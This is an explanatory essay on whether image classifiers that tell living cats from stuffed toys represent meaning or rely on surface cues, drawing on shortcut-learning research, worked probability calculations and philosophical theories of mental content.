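# Telling cats from stuffed toys: semantic representation or refined statistical pattern matching?

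## What are the two interpretations of a model that tells cats from stuffed toys?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers. An automatic procedure sets these numbers using labelled examples, so no programmer writes the rules for telling one category from another. Even when a classifier works well, it is therefore unclear whether its numbers represent the kinds of thing in the pictures or only capture statistical regularities in how pictures of those things tend to look.

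Suppose a classifier has two categories, living cats and stuffed toy cats, and sorts nearly every photograph correctly. Something inside the classifier may represent being a living cat, or the classifier may combine fur, seams, eyes and background into an answer without representing life or cats at all.

### From pixels to a score

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and the brightness of each pixel can be recorded as a number between 0 and 1. Quanta Magazine's introductory guide *How Can AI ID a Cat?* uses a 50-by-50 grid, which gives 2,500 numbers per picture. If those numbers are treated as coordinates, each picture is a point in a space of 2,500 dimensions. Cat pictures fill some complicated region of that space, like a territory on a map, and the classifier needs a boundary around it.

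The network's parameters are adjustable numbers that determine where the boundary lies. They start out random, so the boundary is useless at first. The training procedure feeds in a labelled photograph and compares the network's output with the label. If the output is wrong, the procedure changes the parameters slightly to move the boundary towards the misplaced point. After many repetitions, the boundary correctly separates most of the training photographs.

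Networks rarely draw this boundary among raw pixels. Their earlier layers convert the pixels into a different, usually shorter list of numbers, the *embedding*, and the boundary runs through the space of embeddings. A common source of embeddings is CLIP, a vision-language model, meaning a model trained on images together with text. The version that Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, used converts any picture into 512 numbers. Write $\mathbf{e}$ for that list. The simplest cat-or-toy classifier then computes

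$$s = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e} + b$$

and outputs "living cat" when $s$ is positive and "toy" otherwise. The 512 weights in $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ are whatever values separated the labelled examples. They come with no label saying which property of the photographs they track.

The classifier is tested on photographs that were not used in training. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, presents this as the one trick on which the field depends: researchers divide the data into a training set and a test set, allow anything on the first, and rank models on the second. This exposes a model that has only memorised its examples, but it is much less useful for detecting subtler failures, because researchers usually make the two sets by splitting one collection at random, so both sets contain the same regularities. If the toys in the collection sit on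 white shop backgrounds, the test photographs of toys will be new to the model but will have the same backgrounds.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example of the problem. It describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars always appeared in one pair of opposite corners and the moons in the other. The network could have solved the task by using the object's shape, its position or the number of white pixels. It did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when the objects were moved to other places, which showed that it had used position.

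### The two claims

The *semantic interpretation* is that the model has an internal state that stands for being a living cat, and that its answers depend on that state. What "stands for" requires is a question for theories of representation. The *pattern-matching interpretation* is that the model's answers depend only on *surface cues*, which are visible properties, such as a seam or fur texture, that correlated with the labels in its training data but are not what the labels mean.

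Finding that a classifier uses fur texture does not refute the semantic interpretation, because a vet who concludes from a photograph that a cat is alive also relies on visible evidence. The two interpretations differ on whether the classifier only detects such cues or also uses them to form a further state about the living animal.

The two interpretations lead to different predictions. If the semantic interpretation is right, the model's answer should stay the same when the cat is shaved or the sofa is cropped out, as long as the picture still contains good evidence of a living animal. An experimenter should also be able to change the answer from "living cat" to "toy" by altering the network's internal state directly (an *intervention*), without changing the photograph. If the model also produces text, the same state should affect what it outputs about whether the thing in the picture needs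 feeding.

Under the pattern-matching interpretation, the model's answer should change with the surface cues, and its accuracy should drop when those cues no longer correlate with the label. A surface cue that works on the training data and similar test data but fails when the correlation breaks is called a *shortcut*. A model with many redundant cues would also stay accurate after losing one, so stable accuracy under a single change is weak evidence of a semantic representation.

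### Two models that both score 97%

Suppose we test two trained classifiers on 1,000 living cats and 1,000 stuffed toys. Model A responds to fabric and seams, while Model B responds to signs of a living body, such as moist eyes and weight carried on tensed legs. Each model classifies 970 of the cats and 970 of the toys correctly, but they make different mistakes. Model A misses 30 cats, mostly ones half under blankets, and 30 toys whose seams face away from the camera. Model B misses 30 cats asleep in a ball and 30 toys with expensive glass eyes. Both models score 97% overall and within each category, so these scores don't distinguish them.

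Comparing the two models picture by picture helps less than one might hope. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, give the rate at which two decision makers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ will agree by chance, when all that counts is whether each was right or wrong:

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

With both accuracies at 0.97, this comes to 0.9409 + 0.0009 = 0.9418. If their errors are independent, A and B will agree on about 1,884 of the 2,000 photographs, including about two that both get wrong, even though they respond to entirely different things. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) does the same calculation at 95% accuracy, gets 90.5%, and concludes that raw agreement mostly reflects accuracy.

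The remedy in *Beyond accuracy* is to subtract the chance agreement. With $c_{\text{obs}}$ for the agreement actually observed, *error consistency* is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

which is 0 when errors fall independently and 1 when both models fail on exactly the same pictures. For A and B a value near zero would suggest that they work differently, without revealing which of them tracks the living body. One could bring in people as a reference, on the assumption that people go by signs of life. But Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, showed that the measure is noisy, especially near perfect accuracy. In their simulations the 95% confidence interval still covered about 0.2 units of $\kappa$ at 400 trials, roughly the size of the gap that earlier work had reported between humans and machines. Here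 the whole comparison would rest on 60 errors per model.

Even a perfect match would not settle which interpretation is right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting algorithms that always return the same output but use different procedures.

Real training produces pairs of models that, like A and B, score alike but give different answers on some images. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. All scored very close to 75.9% on held-out images. Yet on average, two copies disagreed on 16% of those images, and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet,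 a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

The ObjectNet figure partly reflects difficulty, since accuracy there was about 26% and networks that are mostly wrong can disagree in many ways. It is harder to explain away their finding that the copies' accuracies spread about twenty times as widely on heavily pixelated photographs as on clean ones. D'Amour and colleagues call a training set-up *underspecified* when it can return many different models with equivalent scores. Their experiment shows that networks made as alike as reasonably possible can have equal scores but different learned rules. It was not meant to identify a semantic network among the fifty, and it does not.

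Model B is not yet a case of the semantic interpretation, because moist eyes and tensed legs are visible properties too. B could reach the same 97% in either of two ways. It might only add up the separate contributions of these properties, in which case it is model A with better cues. Or it might combine the cues into one internal state that the answer then depends on.

### Why cats and stuffed toys

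Cats and stuffed cats make a better test than most pairs of categories. A classifier can separate cats from aeroplanes by outline alone, but a stuffed cat is a *lookalike*, a thing that resembles a member of a category without being one. It shares the cat's shape, often its colouring, and usually its name. It is not alive, but the pixels do not show this directly. Cohen and colleagues chose real things and lookalikes for a related reason: a person looking at a toy or a statue recognises the category it evokes and, at the same time, that it is not a real instance.

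Lookalikes are normally too rare for training to penalise a crude rule. Khurshudov observed, in an essay on leopard-print sofas, that if a training set holds 99 leopards and one such sofa, a rule that always outputs "leopard" is wrong only 1% of the time. In the balanced test case, which has as many toys as cats, a rule that always outputs "cat" is right only 50% of the time, so the model has to learn a difference between them.

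But the model only has to find some difference between cats and stuffed toys. *Two Perils of Binary Categorization* (Jensen and Altschul, 2014) raised this objection to experiments in which animals sort pictures into two groups and researchers then credit them with a concept. It argued that training on two categories produces a classifier tailored to that one discrimination, and demonstrated this with a simple program that relied on low-level image features. With three categories to choose from, the program identified miscellaneous "background" pictures correctly 90% of the time, apparently by elimination, since such pictures have few consistent features of their own. Its performance on these pictures steadily worsened as the number of categories rose towards ten.

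Model A could be doing the same. It might output "toy" when fabric is present and "living cat" for everything else, including a photograph of a brick. It would then have no cat category, and a test set of only cats and toys would not reveal this.

A popular programming course has learners train a network to separate grizzlies, black bears and teddy bears. One learner reported an error rate of about 2.9%, close to that of the two imagined models, in the forum thread *Horrible results in lesson 2 (bears classification)*. The blog post *Bear Classification and Gradio* (2021) tried a classifier of this kind on a photograph of a Maine Coon, a large long-haired breed of cat, and it answered "teddy" with probability 0.847. The network had no cat category, so no available answer was correct. A single picture proves little, but a boundary based on being alive should have put the cat in one of the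 two categories of living animals, not with the stuffed toys.

### Accuracy, reliance and meaning

People easily move from "it gets them right" to "it has learned what makes a cat a cat", but that conclusion involves three separate questions. The first is whether the model is accurate, which its score measures for pictures like the test pictures. The second is what the model relies on, which we can test by finding out which changes to the photograph, or to the network's internal activity, change the answer. The third is whether that reliance amounts to meaning, which takes a theory of representation as well as experiments to settle.

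Researchers often have to use the first answer in place of the other two, because scores are what they have. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes predictive benchmarks (scores on shared test sets) as the dominant method for evaluating machine learning models. But the first answer doesn't settle the other two. If every toy in the test set sits on a white background, a model that ignores backgrounds misses a reliable clue. It may well score lower than a model that relies almost entirely on backgrounds, yet be the better candidate for the semantic interpretation.

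When both interpretations explain a result equally well, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues propose that researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning is an adequate explanation. They adapt this default from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's rule for interpreting animal behaviour. If a 97% score is the only evidence, the default favours the pattern-matching interpretation. It sensibly places the burden of proof on those who claim the high-level ability, but it is not evidence about the network. It would give the wrong answer for model B, at least about fabric and seams.

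The two interpretations may be less opposed than their definitions suggest, and could be ends of a scale. Many models are possible between one that detects a single kind of stitching and one that has a state for living cats. These could use more cues, connect them better and tie them more closely to what living bodies do, and it is not obvious where to draw the line between the two interpretations. Human development offers a precedent. *The Role of Bottom-Up Processing in Perceptual Categorization* reports that infants three to four months old can separate photographs of cats and dogs solely by the statistics of perceptual attributes. Those early categories later develop into adult concepts, which include much more knowledge. However, children build on years of other experience that a two-category classifier lacks.

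Both descriptions could also be true at different levels. Every neural network is a chain of arithmetic with parameters fitted to data, including any network with a state that stands for living cats. "It's just statistics" is therefore true on either interpretation, so it doesn't distinguish them. The pattern-matching interpretation has to be the stronger claim that the model's answers depend only on surface cues.

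*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows that networks can have the same input-output rule but different mechanisms. The researchers compared small networks that turn a pixel's coordinates into its colour, so that a single image displays a network's output for every pixel position. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search, and the researchers trained another conventionally to produce the same image, a skull. The outputs matched across the whole image, so no test on held-out pixels could have told the networks apart. The evolved network had distinct parts for distinct features of the picture, while the trained one had the same information scattered and tangled. When the researchers varied individual weights, evolved networks were far better at changing one underlying feature of the image at a time. These are toy networks,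 much simpler than those that classify photographs, but the result is relevant because the semantic interpretation of the cat classifier is a claim about mechanism.

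## What would make an internal state a representation of living cats?

Since the 1970s, philosophers have tried to explain how a physical state can be about something when nobody has assigned it a meaning. Their usual example is a brain thinking about dogs, and stuffed dogs are one of the hard cases. Their theories therefore apply to the cat classifier with little change.

The classifier's output "living cat" means living cat because English speakers use the words that way and a programmer attached them to that output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* classes this kind of meaning as *derived*, like the meaning of a red octagon, which means "stop" because people have agreed that it does. If the programmer swapped the two labels, the printed answer would change while the network's activity stayed the same. The semantic interpretation requires *underived*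 meaning, so the internal state must stand for living cats because of its own workings and connections.

### Information

Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer carries information about temperature. Fred Dretske built a theory of content on this relation in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. On the simplest version of this theory, a state in the classifier represents living cats if it carries information about whether the picture shows one.

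We can put a number on this for Model A, the fabric detector, and Model B, the body detector. Write $Z$ for the truth about a picture (cat or toy) and $h$ for the model's state, here simply its answer. The *mutual information* between them is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the picture before we look at the state, and $H(Z\mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With equal numbers of cats and toys, the starting uncertainty is 1 bit. An answer that is right 97% of the time in both categories leaves about 0.19 bits, so each model's answer carries about 0.81 bits about living cats. The fabric detector carries exactly as much as the body detector.

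Information alone also can't account for mistakes. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that carrying information is *factive* for Dretske, meaning that a state carries the information that a cat is present only when a cat is present. If representing were the same thing, no state could represent a toy as a cat. Mutual information is an average over many pictures, so it allows for errors, but it doesn't distinguish them from correct answers. A classifier that answered "toy" for every cat and "living cat" for every toy would still carry the full 1 bit.

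### The disjunction problem

Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty its best-known form in 1984. Model B's cat state switches on for 970 living cats and for 30 toys with expensive glass eyes. The state may mean "living cat" and have been wrong 30 times, or it may mean "living cat or toy with expensive glass eyes" and have been right all 1,000 times. The causal facts fit both interpretations. The researcher counts 30 errors, but does so using labels whose own meaning is derived.

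A representation must be able to be wrong. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, argue that this capacity for error distinguishes a representation from a mere causal effect or a reflex. They give the example of a frog whose neural state responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If the state means "fly or bee", the frog never makes a mistake. Similarly, a toy that activates the classifier's state causes an error only if the state means "cat". If the state means "moist-looking eyes", a toy with moist-looking eyes has triggered it correctly.

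The pattern-matching interpretation amounts to one answer to the disjunction problem. On this interpretation, the state represents something close to the pixels, such as a texture or a glint, and the people who read the output supply the meaning "living cat". Causal theories cannot easily rule this out because a cat affects the classifier only through light, pixels and early layers, each of which causes the state as much as the cat does.

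Dennis Stampe suggested in 1977 that only causes operating under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view, should count toward what a state represents. This would exclude a toy glimpsed at dusk, but not Model B's glass-eyed toys, which sit in good light. Reading "normal" as "common" doesn't exclude them either, because toys are as common as cats in our test set. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* point out that a red face likewise has many common causes, including sunburn and exertion.

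Fodor's own solution was *asymmetric dependence*, the idea that toys trigger the cat state only because cats do. If cats stopped triggering it, toys would too, but a model could stop responding to toys and still respond to cats. On this account, the state means "cat" because the dependence runs one way.

Fodor discussed a problem with his theory that is especially awkward for an image classifier. Suppose cats trigger the state only through a certain look. If cats changed their appearance, they would no longer trigger the state, but anything with the old look still would. The state therefore depends more basically on the look, so under the theory it represents the look rather than cats. If many different looks trigger the state, no single link is basic, and under the theory the state represents nothing. People also see cats from many angles, so this second result would mean that human thoughts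 about cats represent nothing either, which suggests that the theory is at fault.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry concludes that no solution is generally accepted. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* reports a conversation with three philosophers who considered the whole programme a failure, though the blogger thinks it made important progress.

### What the state is for

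A column of mercury responds to both temperature and air pressure, and its function determines whether it is a thermometer or a pressure gauge. In *teleological* theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* defines them, the content of a mental representation also depends at least partly on functions.

In the version that Ruth Millikan and others developed, natural selection supplies the function. Suppose some rabbits have neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze. These rabbits survive more often, so the neurons spread, and their function is to register dogs. If a stuffed dog makes the neurons fire, the firing is a mistake.

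Fodor objected that freezing at anything that looks like a dog would have kept the rabbits alive equally well, so selection may have favoured sensitivity to dog lookalikes. Millikan and Karen Neander replied that dogs eat rabbits and lookalikes don't, so dogs explain why the neurons spread. Nicholas Agar answered that, by this reasoning, the state should mean something like "predator of such and such a kind", not "dog".

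For a network, training takes the place of natural selection. Dretske had already proposed that learning could give internal states their functions. In his example, which is close to what happens to our classifier, a teacher trains a learner to separate flesh-and-blood dogs from foxes, stuffed dogs and papier-mâché dogs. After training, any "dog" response to a stuffed dog counts as false.

Fodor raised two objections. The first is that nobody can say when learning ends, but this hardly applies to a network whose engineers freeze its parameters on a known date. The second is more serious. Suppose no toy in the training set had glass eyes, and the first glass-eyed toy the network sees after training activates the cat state. The toy would have done the same if it had been shown on the last day of training, so we could say that the network learned "living cat or glass-eyed toy". One could reply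 that the teacher meant "living cat", but then the state's meaning would again be derived from the teacher's intentions.

Training rules out some candidates for what a state represents, because it penalises the network for treating the toys in the training set as cats. It leaves open every alternative that the training set never separated from "living cat". If every toy appeared on a white background and every cat on some other background, "object on a non-white background" would fit the training data just as well, and nothing in the training history would favour "living cat" over it. What a state can represent therefore depends partly on which toys the training set contained.

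Millikan also distinguished the producer of a signal from its consumer. In *Teleosemantics* (2016), David Papineau explains this with monkeys that respond to a call. On his account, the call's content is the circumstance in which the response would help the responding monkey survive. In a bare classifier, the consumer is the final layer, which only outputs a label. The output succeeds when it matches the label a person gave, so the state might mean only "picture that people label a living cat".

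If the same state opened a feeder's food hatch, the response would succeed only when an animal was there to eat the food. Food released for a toy would be wasted. If engineers kept the network because it got cats fed, its state would have a better claim, on Millikan's account, to be about living cats. Even then, Agar could suggest that it represents "hungry animal at the hatch" instead.

### Role in inference, and Putnam's robot cats

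According to *conceptual role* theories, a state gets its meaning from what leads to it and what follows from it, so a state means "living cat" if it leads to conclusions such as "breathes" and "needs food". Millière and Buckner describe Piantadosi and Hill's argument that meaning doesn't require reference to a thing in the world, because "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful without a clear referent.

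A two-category classifier does badly on this account, since its state leads only to one of two labels. A model that also produces text has a better chance of qualifying. But if meaning depends on the whole network of inferences, any revision to the network could change every meaning in it. Training a model on one new fact about cat litter, for example, could change what its cat state means. Millière and Buckner also question whether correlations learned from text amount to inferential roles or only simulate them.

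In 1962, Hilary Putnam imagined discovering that the creatures we call cats are robots and always have been, though they look like animals and nearly everyone believed they were. He argued that we could truly say that cats had turned out to be robots. If he is right, "cat" refers to those creatures whatever they are, and neither their appearance nor our usual beliefs about them would settle what the word refers to.

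The dissertation *Could Cats Turn Out to Be Robots?* (1990) compares the claim that cats might turn out to be robots with the view, held by followers of Saul Kripke, that cats are necessarily animals. The two are compatible if "might" describes what we could discover rather than how cats could have been. But we already know that cats aren't robots, so it is hard to see in what sense we could still discover that they are.

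Putnam's case also shows that the label "living cat" combines two properties, being alive and being a cat. Robot cats would be neither alive nor stuffed toys. A classifier could separate our cats from our toys by representing life and nothing specific to cats, or by representing something specific to cats but not life. Testing it on pictures of living dogs and toy dogs would help distinguish these possibilities.

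Putnam later argued more generally that "meanings ain't in the head", as quoted in course notes from the MIT Open Learning Library. On a planet where robots look exactly like our cats, engineers could train a network identical to ours on photographs that match ours pixel for pixel, and end up with the same parameters. On Putnam's view, their network's state could refer to robots and ours to cats. Examining the parameters would not reveal the difference, so experiments on a network have to take its surroundings and history as given.

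### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions that philosophers widely accept and makes them testable in language models, without choosing between these theories. She regards the conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

The *Information* criterion requires the network's activity to carry information about the property. For the classifier, this means we can tell from its activity that a picture shows a living cat. Harding tests for such information with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activity, and checks the probe on inputs it was not trained on.

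*Use* requires the system to rely on that information to perform its task. We can test this by removing the information about living cats, leaving the rest of the activity unchanged, and checking whether the sorting gets worse. Leaving the rest unchanged is difficult because the same activity may also carry information about fur and fabric.

*Misrepresentation* requires that the activity could in principle be wrong about the property. When the model answers "living cat" for a toy, we can check whether its state is in the setting it normally has for cats. Millière and Buckner suggest a further step. In our case, we would shift the state to its toy setting and see whether the answer changes to "toy". If it does, we have some evidence that the state was wrong about the toy and caused the error. They add that this works only once a theory has supplied a standard of correctness.

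*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops one of the three conditions, misrepresentation, and objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes the resulting claims less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds misrepresentation redundant for identifying beliefs, and adds requirements of coherence and uniformity. The objection about tasks is sound here, because a state that separates cats from toys may not respond sensibly to other objects, such as a brick. The misrepresentation condition still seems worth keeping, because the question is about lookalikes.

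As they stand, though, the three conditions are too easy to meet. Model A is a fabric detector, yet its score, the single number that determines its answer, meets all three. The score carries information about living cats, and the answer depends on it. The score is also wrong for 30 toys whose seams are out of sight, and changing its sign in those cases would correct the answers.

It passes because "living cat" and "no visible fabric" nearly always go together in these pictures. To separate them, we need *cue-conflict cases*, where the surface cues suggest the wrong answer, such as a living cat in a knitted jumper or a toy with no visible seams. On such pictures, Model A's score will depend on whether fabric is visible.

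### Do models have semantics at all?

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) identifies five positions in the literature on language models and argues for a sixth. He separates *inferential* semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text, from *referential* semantics, which concerns relations between words and the world. The last column below extends each position to the cat state of a vision-language model such as CLIP.

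| Position | What would supply the meaning | Consequence for the cat state |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | Nothing, since training teaches only the forms of language | It has no meaning, however well the model sorts |
| Inferential only | Relations to other expressions | It connects "cat" with "breathes" but refers to nothing |
| Inferential and referential, from internal causes | A structure of concepts that matches the structure of what they refer to | It refers if its relations to other states match how cats relate to other things |
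| Inferential and referential, from external causes | A chain of use running back through human text | It refers because the people who wrote the captions referred to cats |
| Referential for chatbots only | Learning from human feedback | It refers to nothing in CLIP but might in a chatbot |
| Søgaard's own | Internal and external causes together | Both its structure and its history matter |

His objection to relying on external causes alone resembles the problem of surface cues. In his example, two models learn from the same text, which contains one sentence about Benny slamming a door. Both predict "door" correctly, but one relies on "slams" and the other on "Benny". Because they have the same external history, a purely external theory gives no reason to say that the model relying on "slams" understands better. The same would be true of Models A and B if they had learned from the same photographs.

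Søgaard's evidence for internal structure is that researchers can match up the word spaces of different languages, and of text and images, with little or no supervision. He takes this to support a weak form of reference, to other representations of the world. But a model could place "cat" near "dog" and far from "aeroplane", just as people do, without separating living cats from toys. We can therefore infer little about that distinction from the overall structure until someone measures it specifically.

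Søgaard rejects the view that only chatbots understand language because fine-tuning might leave a model's parameters unchanged, and then two identical models would differ in whether they understand language. Anyone who accepts Putnam's two-planet argument already allows that identical networks can differ in meaning. But Putnam's planets contain different things, while Søgaard's models differ only in that one went through a stage of training that changed nothing.

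Millière and Buckner consider the role of training history, discussing a proposal by Mollo and Millière that fine-tuning on human preferences can give a language model's states the function of tracking the world, because it selects for factual accuracy. On that proposal, access to images is neither necessary nor sufficient for a state to have this function. CLIP is a difficult case because its training rewarded matching pictures with their captions, and people often call a plush cat a "cat". A CLIP state that responds to both living and plush cats may be doing what training selected it to do, in which case responding to the toy isn't a mistake.

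### If pattern matching is part of intelligence

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, conclude that pattern matching is a key ingredient of intelligence, not an alternative to it. They replaced most of the content words in English passages with nonsense and asked language models to translate the results. Given the surrounding passage, a model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair", where the original had "a second chair". Some passages were too recent or too private to have been in the training data.

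They also argue that human thought is less rule-governed than people suppose. Nearly all the adults they tested could define an even number, but many still took numbers like 798 to be odd. When asked to pick out triangles, people who said that every three-sided polygon is a triangle left out scalene ones, whose sides are all unequal.

The nonsense translations are striking, but the paper gives only selected examples and leaves the full results for later. In one revealing error, "relative mediocrity" in a sports report came back as "steady growth", which fits the sentence but reverses its meaning.

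If Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas are right, matching patterns does not count against having a semantic representation, and neither does an occasional error on an odd-looking cat, since people make such errors too. But the pattern-matching interpretation of the classifier is the narrower claim that it relies on surface cues, and this still predicts different behaviour from a semantic representation. One test is a toy made of a material that was absent from the training set, such as glazed china. A model that recognises toys by fabric and seams would have no cue for "toy" and would probably answer "living cat", whereas a model with a state for living cats should not, because the image contains too little evidence of life. The two interpretations also predict different results when an experimenter changes the state and leaves the cues alone.

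### Working criteria

The following criteria don't depend on any one theory of meaning, and experiments can show that a model meets or fails each of them.

1. The state separates living cats from toys on unseen cue-conflict cases. If its accuracy falls to 50% or below on a balanced set of them, it has followed the cues.
2. The state switches on for living cats and stays off for bricks and living dogs. A state that also responds to living dogs may represent life, which is a different content.
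3. The same state responds to different evidence of a living cat, such as the eyes when the body is hidden and the posture when the face is turned away. Separate routes from each cue to the answer count against the semantic interpretation.
4. Changing the state changes the answer while the information about fur, fabric and background stays the same. If the answer stays the same too, the model isn't using the state.
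5. When a toy fools the model, the state is in its cat setting, and resetting it corrects the answer. The model's training must also have treated toys as wrong answers.
6. In a model that can do more than sort pictures, the state affects other conclusions that depend on being alive, such as whether the thing needs food.

A model that fails the cue-conflict test or doesn't use the state gives the semantic interpretation very little support, whatever else it does. Whether the state affects the model's other conclusions matters most to those who think meaning depends on inference, but a model that only classifies images can't be tested for this. None of the criteria tests reference in Putnam's sense, because a network trained on photographs of perfect robot cats would get the same results. Experimenters can vary only the cues they have thought of, so passing on one set of cue-conflict pictures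 is weaker evidence than passing on several sets that vary different cues.

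## How far can surface cues alone carry a model?

Photographs of cats differ from photographs of stuffed toys in many visible ways, and a classifier can use any of them. The table lists seven of these cues, each with a case where it would mislead the classifier.

| Cue | Living cat | Stuffed toy | Misleading case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface texture | Separate hairs that follow the body | Even pile or woven fabric | Toy with long synthetic fur |
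| Seams | None | Stitching on limbs and belly | Cat in a knitted jumper |
| Eyes | Wet, with pupils that vary with the light | Plastic buttons or thread | Toy with glass eyes |
| Limb posture | Legs carry the body's weight | Limbs splay or hang | Cat lying limp on a sofa |
| Proportions | Small head, long limbs | Large head, short limbs | Kitten |
| Background | Homes and gardens | Plain white or a shop shelf | Toy on a child's bed |
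| Photographic style | Snapshots, often blurred | Even lighting, sharp focus | Studio portrait of a show cat |

None of these cues is reliable alone, but a classifier can do well by combining them, even if it has no internal state that represents a living cat.

### Five weak cues

Suppose a classifier uses texture, seams, eyes, posture and background. Each cue gives one vote for "living cat" or "toy" and is right 80% of the time, for cats and toys alike. Suppose also that the cues err independently, so that misleading eyes make misleading seams no more likely. The classifier outputs the majority answer, which is right whenever at least three cues are right:

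$$\binom{5}{3}(0.8)^3(0.2)^2+\binom{5}{4}(0.8)^4(0.2)+(0.8)^5 = 0.2048+0.4096+0.3277 = 0.9421$$

Five mediocre cues therefore give 94.2% accuracy. Seven would give 96.7%, almost the score of the imagined models A and B. The simple classifier that computes $s = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e} + b$ can take this vote if the embedding contains the cues and the weights are equal. When there are as many toys as cats, no other way of combining the five votes is more accurate.

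Now consider a realistic toy with long synthetic fur, hidden seams and glass eyes. The first three cues usually vote for "living cat", so each is right only 20% of the time. Posture and background are still right 80% of the time. The majority can be right in three ways:

| Right votes from posture and background | Probability | Right votes needed from the reversed cues | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
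| 2 | 0.64 | At least 1 of 3 | 0.488 | 0.3123 |
| 1 | 0.32 | At least 2 of 3 | 0.104 | 0.0333 |
| 0 | 0.04 | All 3 | 0.008 | 0.0003 |

The products add up to 0.3459, so accuracy on such toys is 34.6%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy would be 85.0% with only one cue reversed and 65.4% with two.

A test set can easily hide this collapse. If one toy in a hundred is realistic, overall accuracy on toys falls only from 94.2% to 93.6%.

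The independence assumption overstates the vote's accuracy, because real cues tend to fail together. For instance, a plain background and even lighting both come from shop photography. If all five cues always agreed, the vote would be no more accurate than a single cue, at 80%.

Real networks can also get far on local evidence. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports scores for BagNets, networks that process a picture only in small patches and can't relate distant parts of it. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which can hold some fur or a bit of an edge but not a cat, a BagNet had the right label among its five best guesses, out of 1,000 ImageNet labels, for 70.0% of the photographs. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels it reached 86.4%, against 92.9% for an unrestricted ResNet-50.

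### How shortcuts arise

In their review of shortcut learning, which includes the stars and moons example, Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by the tests they pass. An overfitting rule works on the training data but fails on new data of the same kind. A shortcut works on both but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data. The intended solution works on all three.

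One explanation for models' reliance on surface cues is that training rewards any feature that separates the categories, even one that has little to do with what defines them. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a network can score well by detecting grass and then miss a cow on a beach. One network described an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Another learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, sometimes by a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's rate of pneumonia to predict the disease. More data doesn't automatically help, because cows often stand on grass in real life and a larger collection will show more of them there.

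Animals take shortcuts too. The review recounts an anecdote about rats that navigated a maze by smelling the paint. They had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which surprised the experimenters because rats see colour poorly.

The wolf and husky classifier in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) is a well-known example of a shortcut, but the researchers created that shortcut deliberately. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then fitted a simple linear classifier to features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

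The researchers made this bad classifier on purpose, to test whether people would notice the fault. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. The students then saw the same photographs with explanations that marked the regions each prediction relied on. After that, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

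The study is evidence that explanations help people notice a shortcut. It doesn't show how often networks learn to rely on snow from ordinary photographs, because the researchers chose the photographs to produce that result.

The same paper also describes a shortcut that the researchers did not plant. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on web pages on the same subjects. Many of its cues, such as author names and message headers, were useless outside the newsgroups. When the researchers removed many of these by hand, the score on posts fell to 88.6% and the score on web pages rose to 69.0%, so anyone choosing by the score on posts would have kept the classifier that did worse on web pages.

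### Texture against shape

Texture is one of the most studied surface cues in image classifiers. Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to give a photograph of a cat the texture of elephant skin. ResNet-50 assigned "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and none of its top three predictions was a cat.

They made 1,280 conflict images in this way across 16 categories, using only objects and textures that all four of their networks had recognised in the original photographs. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then picked a category. The measure, *shape bias*, counts only the answers that match either the shape or the texture:

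$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

People scored 95.9% and ResNet-50 scored 22.1%. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

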